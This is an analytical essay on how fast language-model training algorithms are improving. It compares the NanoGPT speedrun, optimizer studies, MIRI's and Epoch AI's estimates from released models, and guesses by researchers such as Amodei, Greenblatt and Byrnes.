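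The result is almost the same as the 1.6x a year from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the agreement is partly coincidence. Their figure includes the change from LSTMs to transformers, which the contest leaves out because its baseline is already a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the only years both cover, their experiments predict a gain of 2.85x, while the contest's average rate implies 6.8x. Their list of innovations may be incomplete, and contestants may have found tricks that work only for this target. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the innovations probably won't scale. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, the gains were only slightly smaller than at 124 million.

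Fixing the data and model size makes the contest fair, but it excludes two important sources of progress: choosing a better dataset and training a smaller model on more text. Karpathy's replications suggest that the effect could be large. His version of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. Including a tenfold gain like this would raise the total to about 300x and the rate to about 2.2x a year.

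Only part of that tenfold gain comes from cleaner text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same documents many times, which is less useful than training on new text, and Karpathy's dataset may suit HellaSwag particularly well. A rough estimate of the gain from data quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, is 2x to 4x over the period. The contest also can't measure improvements that help only much larger models.

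### Optimizers and the problem of weak baselines

Some of the most careful recent comparisons concern optimizers. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years and adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat each layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Several papers have claimed that new optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW.

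Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, attribute many of these claims to poorly tuned baselines. A number of the papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer could appear to double efficiency without being any better. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning every setting of each optimizer in turn on the smaller models until further changes stopped helping. The largest gain over AdamW was 1.4x, on models with about 100 million parameters. The gain fell to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters, and they predict from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

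That improvement would shrink with scale, whereas the transformer's grows. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a steady gain of about 1.4x for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer, including AdamW, on the smallest model and used theoretical rules to adjust the settings for larger ones. When they left the settings unadjusted, the gain quickly disappeared. With the adjustments that suit AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1x. To check the settings on the larger models, they doubled and halved the main ones and got equal or worse results.

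Qiu and colleagues' explanation is stronger for models of this size, because they could make the gain fade or persist by changing only the settings. They also point out that small tuning errors matter a lot, because with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, as large as the whole gain they measured. Neither group tested models above 1.4 billion parameters, so the disagreement about larger models is unresolved.

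The ranking of optimizers varies between experiments. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov and colleagues also tuned 11 methods extensively, but found that two other alternatives to AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because these experiments processed less text at each step, which favours different methods.

Muon also seems to help mixture-of-experts models. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon reached a chosen loss with 1.55x less compute than AdamW, and a variant of Muon with 2.01x less. The fitted curves had nearly identical exponents, so the gains should stay roughly constant as runs grow. The reported error ranges are narrow (1.49x to 1.63x for Muon), but they reflect only how much the runs scatter around the curves, so they would not reveal a badly tuned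 baseline.

Theory gives some reason to think that an optimizer could change the exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) simulated a simplified learning problem in which a stand-in for Muon had an exponent of 0.31 and a stand-in for AdamW had one of 0.16. They say it is an open question whether this carries over to large language models, and the experiments on real language models show little sign of it so far.

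A constant gain of 1.4x is useful, but at a rate of 3x a year it equals less than four months of progress. A developer would need more than three such separate gains every year to sustain that rate, and they would have to combine without the losses that Gundlach and colleagues found.

### Newer architectures

Mixture-of-experts designs could provide a larger gain, although the evidence is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2x or less comes from a few older comparisons that mostly kept the number of experts fixed. One paper reports 3x, but it did not compare each design at its best settings for the same compute. Later work predicts that the advantage over ordinary transformers grows with the training budget, and that developers can increase it further by choosing the size of the experts well. If so, Gundlach and colleagues were wrong to treat the gain as constant, and larger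 laboratories benefit more from the design than the estimate implies.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a new scale-dependent improvement. The researchers began training with a relatively shallow transformer and added layers partway through. They reasoned that networks learn simple patterns first, so the extra layers are more useful later in training. They fitted a separate training recipe for each design, which makes a weak baseline less likely.

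The growing model needed 1.55x less compute than a standard transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8x less at 1.2 × 10²¹. The larger run used eight times as much compute as any run used to fit the curve, and its result matched the curve's prediction. The researchers project a gain of 2.7x at 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest test. If the projection is right, compute growth of 4.5x a year would increase the gain by only about 7% a year, less than half as much as in the worked example. A much simpler change, which normalises the signal between groups of layers and feeds an earlier result back in, reduced the compute needed by 1.25x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that gain also grew with scale.

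Chen and colleagues also report that their largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20x less compute. Growing the model during training accounts for only 1.8x of this. The remaining factor of about 11 is the gap between GPT-3 and their baseline, a standard transformer, and it includes any improvement in the training data. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the full 20x works out to about 1.6x a year, although a laboratory with a better recipe than theirs would show a faster rate.

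## What comparisons of released models show

The experiments and replications suggest rates of about 1.6x to 2.2x a year. Researchers who compare released models usually get higher rates, as high as 60x in one analysis. These comparisons cover recent models far larger than those in the experiments. But they rely on benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, and on outsiders' estimates of training compute, because developers often don't publish it.

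### MIRI's catch-up estimate

The 60x comes from MIRI's December 2025 analysis, by Aaron Scher, of models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher set out to measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly it gets easier to match existing models. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few he thought were wrong, and kept only those rated "confident" or "likely". He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages a model's scores on ten benchmarks.

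Scher set a threshold at every five points of the index. At each threshold, he went through the models in order of release and kept those that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope is the yearly rate for that level of capability.

| Index score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute needed | Weight in the average |
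|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 15.7× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 10.9× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 16.6× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 25.9× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11.3× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16x. The weighted average is 1.76 orders of magnitude, or 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x. He chose the weights by judgement. He gave the lowest capability levels less weight because he thinks higher levels matter more and because the data on weak models are poor. He gave no weight to levels from 50 up, where each line joins just two models released less than two months apart.

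Most of the gap between the median of 16x and the weighted average of 57x comes from the 45-point level. Its rate of 30,000x a year is extrapolated from less than seven months of data. The size of that extreme rate affects the weighted average but not the median. Without this level, the weighted average would be about 25x.

The line at 45 points is so steep partly because of the order in which two models were released. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach that score, and it used a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week, and if Claude had come out first, Grok 3 would not be on the line. Removing Grok 3 lowers the rate at this level to about 3,300x, which is still implausible.

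Scher forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He had previously believed the rate was 3x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 points with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. A critic of the analysis predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13x. The two largely agreed on how fast the compute needed for that score would fall, but the critic doubted that all of the fall should count as algorithmic progress.

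### Two Qwen models

As a check on the trend, Scher compared two models from Qwen, a Chinese developer that publishes unusually detailed technical reports. He estimated that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and performed better. At 57x a year, this elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend well. But Scher picked these models partly because he expected the newer one to be especially efficient, so the comparison shows that gains this fast happen, not that they are typical.

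The newer model is also a reasoning model, which generates a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Although the newer model took one-eleventh as much compute to train, Scher estimates that running the tests cost roughly $38 with it and $3.40 with the older model.

Scher's main analysis counts only pre-training compute for most models but uses scores from after post-training, so it can't give a rate for pre-training alone. The Qwen pair comes closer to giving that rate, because he also compared the two base models, which had not yet gone through post-training, and found their capabilities very close. Reasoning training therefore can't explain the whole elevenfold saving, and much of it must come from pre-training, including any improvement in the data. An elevenfold saving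 in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 46x a year, which is very high for pre-training, but the estimate comes from one hand-picked pair.

### Which way the errors run

Most of the known problems with the analysis make the rate too high. For example, the compute figures for distilled models leave out the compute used for their teacher models, which inflates the rate if it is meant to describe the frontier. Scher included distilled models on purpose, arguing that the saving is real because a developer trying to catch up can learn from existing models. His argument supports using the figure as a catch-up rate, but not as a frontier rate.

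Reasoning training also raises the estimate. Later models are more likely to have had it, and Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from extra computation when the model is used. Scher replied that a new training method is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. He also thinks running costs are usually too small to affect whether someone could do something dangerous with a model, and cites a study in which working cyberattacks cost about $24 each. His critic answered that running costs do matter for most economically useful work. Scher's defence doesn't support using his estimate as a rate of pre-training progress, because reasoning training is part of post-training.

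Benchmarks favour newer models in two further ways, both of which make progress look greater than it is. Test questions leak into the training data over time, and developers train for the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain. The index gives a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, and two years earlier almost nobody was training models for such tasks. Anson Ho, in his newsletter for Epoch AI, thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

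Errors in the compute estimates are unlikely to cancel out in Scher's method, because it selects the model with the lowest compute at each step. This favors models whose compute is underestimated and usually excludes those whose compute is overestimated. An early version gave an estimate of about 200x a year because a couple of database entries were wrong. Even with accurate figures, the results would be noisy. Mertens and Thompson (2026) found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40x in compute efficiency, so a new record may reflect one unusual model more than the state of the field.

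The starting points of the lines are another weakness. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although weaker models had already reached the lowest of these. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3, but its training compute is unknown. Starting a line with a model as large as GPT-4 makes the later fall in compute look too steep. Missing data can also make the rate come out too low. If a laboratory keeps the training compute of a very efficient model secret, the later part of the line stays too high.

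The critic had first argued that the whole result was due to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The critic withdrew the claim after Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44x for the weighted average and 16x for the median. A fall from 57x to 44x is still large when essentially one model has been removed. Some levels are much more sensitive to the choice of models. At 10 points, leaving out a single model can lower the rate to 1.2x or raise it to ten million. At 30 points, the rate stays between 14x and 26x whichever model Scher leaves out.

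The result stays far above 3x when the rules for including models change. Using only the most certain compute estimates gives a median of 13x and a weighted average of 47x. Using every available estimate gives 70x and 55x. Starting in July 2024, which avoids most of the older models whose index scores were themselves estimates, gives 17x and 71x. These checks can't detect a bias that affects all the versions, such as benchmark targeting, but they make it likely that catch-up progress is well above 3x. The critic agreed, since the original 3x leaves out both distillation and post-training.

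### Separating compute from everything else

Comparing models over several years is difficult because a benchmark that separates the models of 2021 is too easy for those of 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the study.

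They gave each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. It is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. A fitting program finds the numbers that best reproduce all the scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own index using the same statistical model.

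To get from capability to algorithmic progress, the researchers used a simple equation:

C = k·log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The constant k sets how much capability rises as compute grows. The term b covers everything else that improves a model, and the researchers treat its growth over time as algorithmic progress.

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. This was also the main difficulty for the original 3x estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues separated them by estimating k within families of models. Models in a family share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute, so differences in their capability should reflect compute alone. Subtracting k·log F from each model's capability then gives its b.

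Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Among undistilled models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, log F would have to rise by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, a year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the central estimate is 6x a year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Algorithmic progress a year (95% interval) |
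|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The overall range of 1x to 50x comes mostly from k. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the improvement and b explains more, and that each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but they found no good reason to leave it out.

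They also estimated k from all the models with known compute, whatever their recipe. This gave a k of 0.22 and a rate of 2.7x a year (1.1x to 6.5x). That rate is probably too low, because the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Adding distilled models to the main analysis changed the result little, to about 5x a year. Distillation may therefore affect these estimates less than expected, but developers rarely disclose it, so the researchers could not have excluded every distilled model from the main analysis.

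In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues used nearly the same direct method as Scher. Across ten bands of capability, the rates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They consider this method less reliable than their main one. Scher disagrees, because their main result depends on a k estimated from only 12 models, while the direct method uses more. Both objections have merit. The direct method can produce absurd results when releases fall close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million x a year.

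k is also constant in the equation, so the equation can't represent scale-dependent improvements like those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. More importantly for estimating the pre-training rate, b includes the effects of everything except compute, including post-training, better data and longer reasoning at the time of use, so the equation can't separate pre-training improvements from post-training ones.

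### Epoch AI's table of estimates

Ho's February 2026 guide for Epoch AI lists the published estimates for language models in a table. Besides those above, the table includes one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who also used a statistical model.

| Study | What the guide says it covers | Yearly rate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Scher, median | Mostly pre-training | 16× |
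| Scher, overall judgement | Mostly pre-training | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, alternative regression | Mostly pre-training | 20× (7× to 40×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct method | Mostly pre-training | 10× (2× to 400×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× (2× to 40×) |

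The guide uses the label "mostly pre-training" because public data on post-training compute are scarce, so the compute in these studies is nearly all pre-training compute. The label doesn't cover the performance results, which include some benefit from post-training in every study in the table except the first.

The rows are also not independent. Scher and *Rosetta Stone* both used Epoch AI's compute estimates, and Ho led two of the studies. An error in the shared data could raise the estimates in several rows at once.

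Ho concludes that progress is probably "several times per year" and declines to defend any particular number. His best guess, counting all training compute and including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He supports the general range with a single comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. He also gives a reason to doubt his guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model would have to be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough for that, so he suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements account for much of the gain.

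This disagreement affects forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, more than for any other input.

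### The cost of running a model

Another estimate is often cited in support of the original 3x a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied how the price of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the model's lowest available price per token. For the models that gave the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year.

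Prices can fall because competition cuts profit margins or because chips get cheaper. To remove the first effect, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. To remove the second, they divided by the fall in hardware prices. They call the remaining decline, about 3x a year, algorithmic progress.

This is progress in running models. It doesn't confirm a 3x rate of progress in training them, because training and running costs can move in opposite directions. The newer of the two Qwen models was eleven times cheaper to train than the older one, but cost about eleven times more to run on the same tests. The pair shows rapid progress by Scher's method, but would show a decline if compared on running costs, apart from the newer model's higher score.

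The 3x figure also includes distillation and better data, and it averages very different rates. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31x a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7x a year for the lowest, before adjustment for competition or hardware. The price of running the most capable models rose 3x to 18x a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. The 3x figure seems to match the pre-training estimate by coincidence.

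### Faster capabilities and pre-training

AI capabilities have probably improved faster since 2024, but this doesn't show that pre-training has too. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a change of pace on their capability scale and found one in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time.

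A later and more thorough test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found stronger evidence. It used four measures of capability: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; an index based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2; and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and judged them by how well they predicted the results of later models left out of the fit.

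Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit all three best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

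The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation for each answer. None of these changes is an improvement in pre-training. But they all raise b in the equation C = k·log F + b, so this kind of analysis would show faster algorithmic progress even if pre-training methods had not improved.

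OpenAI's models may be an example of this. Scher cites an interview in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that OpenAI had kept building on the same pre-trained model from GPT-4o in April 2024 until December 2025. GPT-5 came out within that period. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. With k at 0.168 and no change in pre-training compute, the equation gives an efficiency gain of nearly 190x. If Brockman's account is accurate, none of that gain came from better pre-training.

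## Informed estimates and the reasons behind them

People at the leading laboratories know the training compute and losses that outsiders have to estimate. Few of them have published a rate of progress, and the best-known figure is a guess. Several outside researchers have also made guesses. The figures range from about 1.3x to 10x a year and differ mostly because people count different things.

### Two guesses from 2025

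The best-known guess comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the rate at "maybe ~4x/year" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements equivalent to multiplying its compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and occasionally by about 10. He discusses the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models separately, so the 4x appears to describe pre-training.

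Amodei's estimate of 4x a year is hard to compare with the original 3x because he measures progress in dollars. In his example, a 2x improvement lets a developer reach a given score for $5 million instead of $10 million, and he notes that new hardware has the same effect. He doesn't make clear whether the 4x includes cheaper hardware. If it does, chips that do more operations per dollar account for about 1.35x of it, by the estimate in *What's going on with AI progress and trends*. That leaves about 3x a year for everything else.

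Amodei also thought that progress had probably sped up a lot since 2020, when his team at OpenAI published a study in which they estimated a rate of about 1.68x a year. But that study dealt mainly with image classifiers. According to *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the study, the transformer needed 61x less training compute to beat a translation system from three years earlier, which works out to 3.9x a year. A rate of 4x a year for language models is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up, although the transformer was an unusually large advance.

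Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published two estimates in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* in May 2025. He guessed that all algorithmic progress, including reinforcement learning, was 4.5x a year, and that the rate for pre-training loss alone had been "somewhat lower than 3x" over the previous two or three years. He thought companies had shifted their effort towards reinforcement learning and towards data that improves useful skills more than it lowers loss. He compared the benefit of extra compute with the progress he thought came from algorithms, a method he describes as eyeballing.

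Losses that OpenAI has published since then seem to fit the lower guess. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (November 2026), sees little difference between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. This is limited support, because the algorithms could have become more efficient without lowering the loss if the later model used less compute.

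Greenblatt has since written more about causes than about rates. In a later comment on *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, he said that pre-training still seemed to bring substantial returns, but that it was unclear whether these came from algorithms, data or scale. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), he gives no yearly factor but estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress. His 2025 figures imply a share of about 55%, calculated on a logarithmic scale with his estimate that compute grows 3.5x a year. At the same compute growth, a 60% share would require algorithmic progress of at least 6.5x a year, and an 80% share at least 150x. A 150x rate is implausible, so he probably didn't mean the shares that literally.

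### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that both Amodei's 4x and the original 3x are misleading. He wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quickly, says he has no experience of training language models, and revised the essay heavily in February 2026 after readers objected. He divides progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
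|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Network designs, optimizers, tokenizers | Under 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data |
| Longer context | Designs that need less memory for long texts | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimizations for a particular set-up | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, or 3× over a later one, with a ceiling |
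| Data | Examples written by experts, filtering, distillation | Important, but no figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well | Reinforcement learning, handling images, tools | None |

He gets his estimate of under 10x for learning algorithms by multiplying up to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5x for several smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2x for newer techniques. That is about 1.3x a year since 2018.

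Byrnes argues that the three published rates are all near 3x a year by coincidence. He accepts the rate for the cost of running models, but attributes Ho and colleagues' 3x largely to the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Amodei's figure of 4x a year puzzles Byrnes more, because it implies that training would become about 16,000x more efficient in seven years, and he can't find nearly that much improvement. He suspects double counting. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40%, until its engineers get utilization back to 60%. If the laboratory records this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and also counts the full capacity of the new chips as growth in compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

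The problem is less serious if one combines Amodei's figure with growth in spending instead of growth in compute. Greenblatt estimates that spending on training grows 2.6x a year, and that training compute grows faster, at 3.5x, because chips get cheaper. Multiplying Amodei's 4x by 2.6x gives 10.4x a year, and multiplying 3x by 3.5x gives 10.5x. So 4x and 3x could describe the same trend, the first per dollar and the second per operation. This doesn't answer Byrnes's main objection, since even 3x a year is far above the 1.3x he attributes to learning algorithms.

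Some commenters pointed out that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not an average since 2018. Byrnes changed his wording, but said he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. One commenter suggested that the growing number of researchers could have made up for the loss of easy improvements.

Another reply, which its author said an AI model had mostly written, reported that large training runs achieved 30% of theoretical chip capacity for a 2019 model and between 38% and 55% in 2024. This increase of less than 2x supports Byrnes's view that better use of hardware has a ceiling and can't sustain an exponential trend.

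The same reply listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach answered that his paper was meant to explain progress only up to 2023, and that he considers several of the later techniques important. After these exchanges, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x. Because a few comments were enough to double or triple the estimate, it is too uncertain to settle whether the rate is now above 3x a year. But an improvement of 3x a year since 2018 would compound to about 6,600x over eight years, so the estimate would have to be far too low for learning algorithms alone to have improved that fast.

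One reader also questioned his account of the original estimate, noting that Ho and colleagues' data include models of different sizes from the same years. Their equation could therefore in principle separate the effects of better methods from those of larger scale, although the reader admitted that the results are very noisy.

### More research and harder research

The main reason to expect faster progress is that the laboratories spend much more on research every year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. These figures presumably include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to how fast research budgets are growing.

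More spending speeds up progress only if the cost of finding an improvement grows more slowly than spending does. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) has some of the few data on that cost. Barnett identified 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what Chinchilla later used. FlashAttention, a 2022 method for computing part of the transformer faster, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

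Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and didn't require full training runs. Among the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x). The processing power of the hardware used in the experiments grew 2.14x a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

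The rate of progress is sensitive to these trends. Suppose a laboratory makes six improvements of 1.2x in its first year, which multiply to about 3x, and the research compute needed for each improvement then grows 2.5x a year, close to Barnett's estimate.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Improvements in the third year | Progress in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.2 | 1.5× |
| 2.5× | 6 | 3× |
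| 4× | 15.4 | 16× |

Research compute grows quickly in all three cases, but progress slows in one, stays constant in another and speeds up in the last. The example exaggerates the speed-up, because in it compute is the only limit on research and improvements never overlap. A laboratory with four times the compute and the same staff won't have four times as many good ideas. Still, compute budgets can grow quickly while progress stays at a constant 3x a year, so their growth doesn't show that the rate has risen.

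Barnett's trend doesn't prove that innovations have become harder to find, either. Researchers with more hardware tended to use more compute, and he notes that they could probably have managed with less. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. His figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies keep secret. They don't measure how much each innovation helped, so they can't give a rate of progress.

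OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* points out that efficiency gains also let researchers run more experiments with the same time and money, because each experiment takes less compute. If a method cuts the compute needed to train a small test model by a factor of three, a laboratory can test three times as many ideas at that level of performance with the same compute. The benefit is smaller if researchers respond by making their test models larger.

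### Help from AI systems

AI systems now do some of the research themselves. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a small public example, the organisers had credited four recent records to AI agents by April 2026 (METR, 2026). In July, METR (2026) compared what people and agents achieved on the speedrun for the same money. The preliminary results suggested that agents were better value than human researchers only for budgets up to a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

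The effect inside companies is harder to estimate. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI tools were as useful to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6x faster, but sped up overall AI progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments also need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more spending on data. If AI tools affect only algorithmic progress, and that accounts for 60% to 80% of overall progress, they speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.2x to 1.3x.

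Speeding up research by some factor raises the yearly rate of progress to the power of that factor. If a laboratory does 1.2 years' worth of research in a year, progress of 3x becomes 3^1.2, or 3.7x. By this calculation, the speed-up Greenblatt guesses would increase 3x to between 3.7x and 4.3x a year, and a twofold speed-up would increase it to 9x.

His guess may already be too low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), contrasts it with METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. By contrast, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*,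 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental pre-training advances as soon as 2027, though this forecast isn't evidence about the present rate.

### Reasons for a slower rate

Some of the largest gains can happen only once. Developers can't switch from recurrent networks to transformers again, and after they corrected the balance between model size and data, only small errors were left to fix. Hardware optimizations have firmer limits, since a laboratory can't use more than 100% of its chips' capacity or store a number in less than one bit. The gain from a one-time change can keep growing, as the transformer's has, but only if training runs use more compute.

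It is less clear that new ideas are getting harder to find. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A threefold speed-up would take about 110 such improvements, which at that price would cost about $275,000, very little for a large laboratory. But the price would probably rise, and some of the tricks might not work in larger models.

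There also seems to be plenty of room for improvement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of trillions. The comparison is rough because people also learn from images, sound and touch. But a gap of more than 50,000x makes it unlikely that current methods are close to the best possible, though it doesn't show how hard better ones are to find.

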